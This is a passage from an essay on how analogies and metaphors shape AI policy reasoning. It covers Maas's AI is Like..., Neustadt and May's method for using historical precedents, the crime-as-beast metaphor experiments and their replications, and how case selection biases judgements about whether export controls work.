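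But plain descriptions can mislead too. *AI is Like…* cites research which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance, which may lead them to think more about future threats. *AI is Like…* also gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a weapon that could travel through space and come down before completing an orbit. The treaty's drafters had described the danger in precise words, without being misled by an analogy, but their description did not cover this weapon.

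A larger difficulty is that many of the facts a government needs are about the future. Analysts can count Huawei's shipments in 2026, but they have to predict its exports in 2032 from how buyers and suppliers behaved in earlier cases, whether or not they mention those cases. Posner's advice works well for questions about the present, such as whether a location check reads a customer's data, but it helps less in predicting what a control will do.

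### Choosing a comparison knowingly

Matthijs Maas, who wrote *AI is Like…*, doubts that people could stop using analogies if they tried. Even politicians who say that AI needs "guardrails" are comparing it to a road. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, quotes Jack Stilgoe responding to a warning that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether guardrails would help, or whether we should move to a different path.

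Maas wants people to notice which comparison they are using and what it leads them to overlook. The table gives some of his examples.

| Comparison | What it draws attention to | What people may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a product | Product safety rules | Harm to rights that doesn't count as harm to consumers |
| AI as a black box | How hard it is to explain a system's output | The choices people made in building it |
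| AI research as open science | Sharing new findings | Misuse of the findings |
| AI research as computer security | Publishing flaws so that defenders can fix them | Weaknesses in society that nobody can patch |
| Data as oil | Ownership, and rivalry between countries | How companies got the data |

A comparison can also affect who gets authority. The American military spent more than a decade treating the internet as a "space" to fight in, like land or sea, and Maas thinks this helped bring about US Cyber Command. He therefore suggests asking which existing institutions a comparison would put in charge. The six earlier tests don't cover this question, but it matters for export controls. Encryption companies dealt with a different department once their products no longer counted as munitions.

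Maas goes too far when he says that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. He describes lawsuits in which artists called AI image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures used in training. Critics of the lawsuits instead compared a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Whether the model contains copies is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Maas warns elsewhere that analogies can attribute features to a technology that it doesn't have.

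### Leaders and their precedents

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised presidents, and the historian Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they assumed that officials would use past cases anyway, usually in a hurry, and proposed a routine to slow them down. Officials should first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they merely presume, then write down how any past case that comes to mind is like the present one and how it differs.

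One of their examples was swine flu. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the pandemic of 1918. President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme in December.

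Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked what evidence would persuade his colleagues to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Neustadt and May recommend asking this kind of question before any large decision. Someone who thinks chip controls will drive customers away from American companies, as the satellite rules did, could answer that they would change their mind if Huawei still had few chips to export several years from now.

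Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how Lyndon Johnson and his advisers used past cases when they decided to fight in Vietnam. Khong found that the advisers drew historical comparisons in private as well as in public, which suggests that they were not using history only to sell decisions made for other reasons. They cited the Korean War most often, and Khong argued that it helps explain the details of what they chose. Korea gave them reason to think that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that China might enter the war if the Americans attacked the North too heavily. In 1965 Johnson sent troops and increased the bombing gradually, rejecting the heavier attacks that some generals wanted.

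At least one official, Under Secretary of State George Ball, had already listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote that South Korea had had a stable government and that the war there had begun with an invasion by about 100,000 troops, while South Vietnam had weak governments and faced a guerrilla war. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, responded by listing differences between the French and American positions, stressing that France had been a colonial power fighting an unpopular war with a divided government at home.

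The routine doesn't prevent mistakes by itself, because an official can make a list to defend a decision as easily as to examine it. The differences Bundy listed were real, but under the fifth of the six tests he also needed to show that those differences would stop guerrillas from outlasting the Americans as they had outlasted the French.

### Beasts and viruses

Khong's evidence comes from a few decisions by a small group of people. Psychologists have tested how simpler comparisons influence much larger groups. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, had 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then wrote what the city should do, and the researchers sorted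 their answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools.

Of the students who read a text comparing crime to a beast, 74% favoured enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read one comparing it to a virus. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them most. In a second experiment, changing a single word produced almost as large a difference. There was no difference when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a text without either word. The effect seemed to depend on comparing crime to a beast or virus, not just on seeing the word.

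Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found a similar effect when people chose from a list of five measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with that list and added a neutral text that called crime a problem. They found no effect of the metaphor, even in an experiment with 1,026 people. In the two experiments that asked for people's views before they read the text, reading about crime made them favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

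Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed in meaning, since people rated it as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. When the researchers counted it as reform and combined part of Steen and colleagues' data with their own new experiment, the effect reappeared. Under the old classification, the same data showed an effect in the opposite direction. They also ran an experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and offered only two measures, police patrols and better education.

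| Experiment | People | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, own proposals | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014, Steen and colleagues' largest | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, combined data, reclassified | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| 2015, two measures | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In Steen and colleagues' experiment, 56% of those who read the neutral text favoured enforcement, so neither metaphor made much difference. The new ratings were a fair reason to reclassify neighbourhood watch, but an effect that reverses when one answer is relabelled is fragile. The experiment with two measures is better evidence. In it, the metaphors made a difference of less than eight points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. The 2011 paper had reported that a metaphor could matter more than party.

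A smaller German study also had mixed results. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the effect among 115 people when they left out answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The effect was not statistically significant when they counted those answers as the original researchers had.

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 experiments, which had no neutral text. They measured each effect as

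*d* = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation shows how widely people's answers vary. Across all the studies *d* was 0.11. For metaphorical words alone it was 0.04, which would move a person in the middle of the group past fewer than 2% of the others. For broader comparisons, such as reporting an election as a game, it was 0.22, enough to move that person past about 9%. A report about who is winning also contains different information from one about policy, so the metaphor may not be responsible for all of the larger effect. The true effects may be smaller still, because studies in journals reported larger ones than unpublished work and dissertations did.

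Most people in these experiments read one text and saw no reply to it. In public arguments over chips, someone who hears them compared to nuclear weapons will probably also hear them compared to game consoles. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on how politicians and journalists present issues, with or without metaphors. The effects on attitudes were medium-sized overall but small when people saw competing presentations.

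A well-chosen word is therefore unlikely to decide AI policy by changing public opinion, which weakens the case for avoiding comparisons altogether. This reasoning applies less to officials like Johnson's, who may rely on a detailed precedent for months.

### Choosing the comparison after the conclusion

People's metaphors for AI are connected with their attitudes to it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% in willingness to use it. The study did not measure support for rules on AI.

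In the survey, people who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. The comparison may have made them distrustful, or they may have distrusted AI already and picked a comparison to match. The survey can't show which happened, and it is just as hard to tell when a company or a politician offers a comparison.

One way to check whether people chose an analogy for its conclusion is to see whether they accept the parts that don't suit their argument. Someone who compares chips with uranium should accept that countries sell each other reactor fuel under licence. Someone who says chip controls will fail as encryption controls did should accept that the encryption controls gave the NSA some extra time. People who drop the example when these facts come up probably did choose it for its conclusion, though the comparison may still be sound.

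A comparison chosen in good faith can also distort what people learn next. In one of the 2011 experiments, people could pick one subject to investigate before advising the city. Of those who had read a description of crime as a beast, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read a description of it as a virus. Similarly, someone who compares chips to encryption will look for smuggling and foreign substitutes, while someone who compares them to uranium will look for inspections and a short list of suppliers. Both will find facts that seem to confirm their view. Each can correct for this by also researching what the other would look for.

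### One vivid case and the usual outcome

The beast and virus experiment has itself become a vivid case that people treat as typical. Cheng and colleagues write that calling crime a virus caused people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment. But in the first experiment, most people who read crime described as a virus still favoured enforcement, and later results were much weaker.

Encryption plays the same part in arguments about technology controls. The story is easy to remember because it has a hero, a T-shirt and a clear ending, but that doesn't make its outcome typical. Nuclear weapons are a less familiar example, and they spread more slowly than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The table compares both cases with three others.

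| Control | What happened | Who could make the item |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software, 1990s | The US government dropped most of the control in 2000, after delaying some products | Programmers in many countries |
| Fast computers, 1990s | The government kept raising the limit | Several companies, or anyone able to link ordinary machines |
| Communications satellites, from 1999 | Sales to China stopped, but American makers lost orders elsewhere | A few American and European companies |
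| Material for nuclear weapons, since the 1970s | Fewer countries built weapons than Kennedy feared | A small number of states and companies |
| The most advanced chip-making machines, since 2019 | The Dutch government withheld the licence needed to ship them to China | One Dutch company, ASML |

The table's other rows make failure look far from certain for controls on technology, though the first row alone might suggest they nearly always fail. Five cases are too few to give a failure rate. Controls lasted longer when few suppliers could make the item and their governments cooperated, which may explain why the results differed. By that measure, Nvidia's best chips belong near the bottom of the table, and open-weight models, once published, belong near the top. But chips are easier to smuggle than ASML's machines because they fit in a suitcase.

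But somebody has to choose the cases, and that person can choose them for the conclusion too. Suppose there have been 20 controls, of which ten worked and ten failed. If someone drew four at random, the chance that all four had failed would be

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 4%

If four controls picked at random had all failed, that would be a good reason to doubt that half of all controls work. But an opponent of controls who knows the history can always find four failures, and a supporter can find four successes, so neither list shows how often controls work.

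Even a fair-minded person will find failures more easily than successes. Smuggled chips and cracked codes make the news, but a country not building a bomb usually doesn't. Controls can also get credit for restraint they didn't cause. Many countries never wanted nuclear weapons, and few armies seemed to want blinding lasers when governments agreed to ban them in 1995. The encryption controls delayed strong encryption but didn't stop it, so whether they succeeded depends on how success is defined. The cases also aren't fully independent, because the same administration relaxed the rules on encryption and computers under pressure from the same industry.

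Researchers can reduce the problem by deciding which cases qualify, and what counts as success, before they look at the outcomes. For instance, they could take every product with a large civilian market that the United States put under export control in a given period, and let someone who disagrees with them add cases. The selection rule still affects the answer. Selecting products with large civilian markets would include encryption and fast computers, while selecting products with only one or two makers would include ASML's machines. Nvidia's chips fit both descriptions, so anyone using either set to predict how controls on those chips will turn out first has to explain which feature made the earlier controls last or fail.
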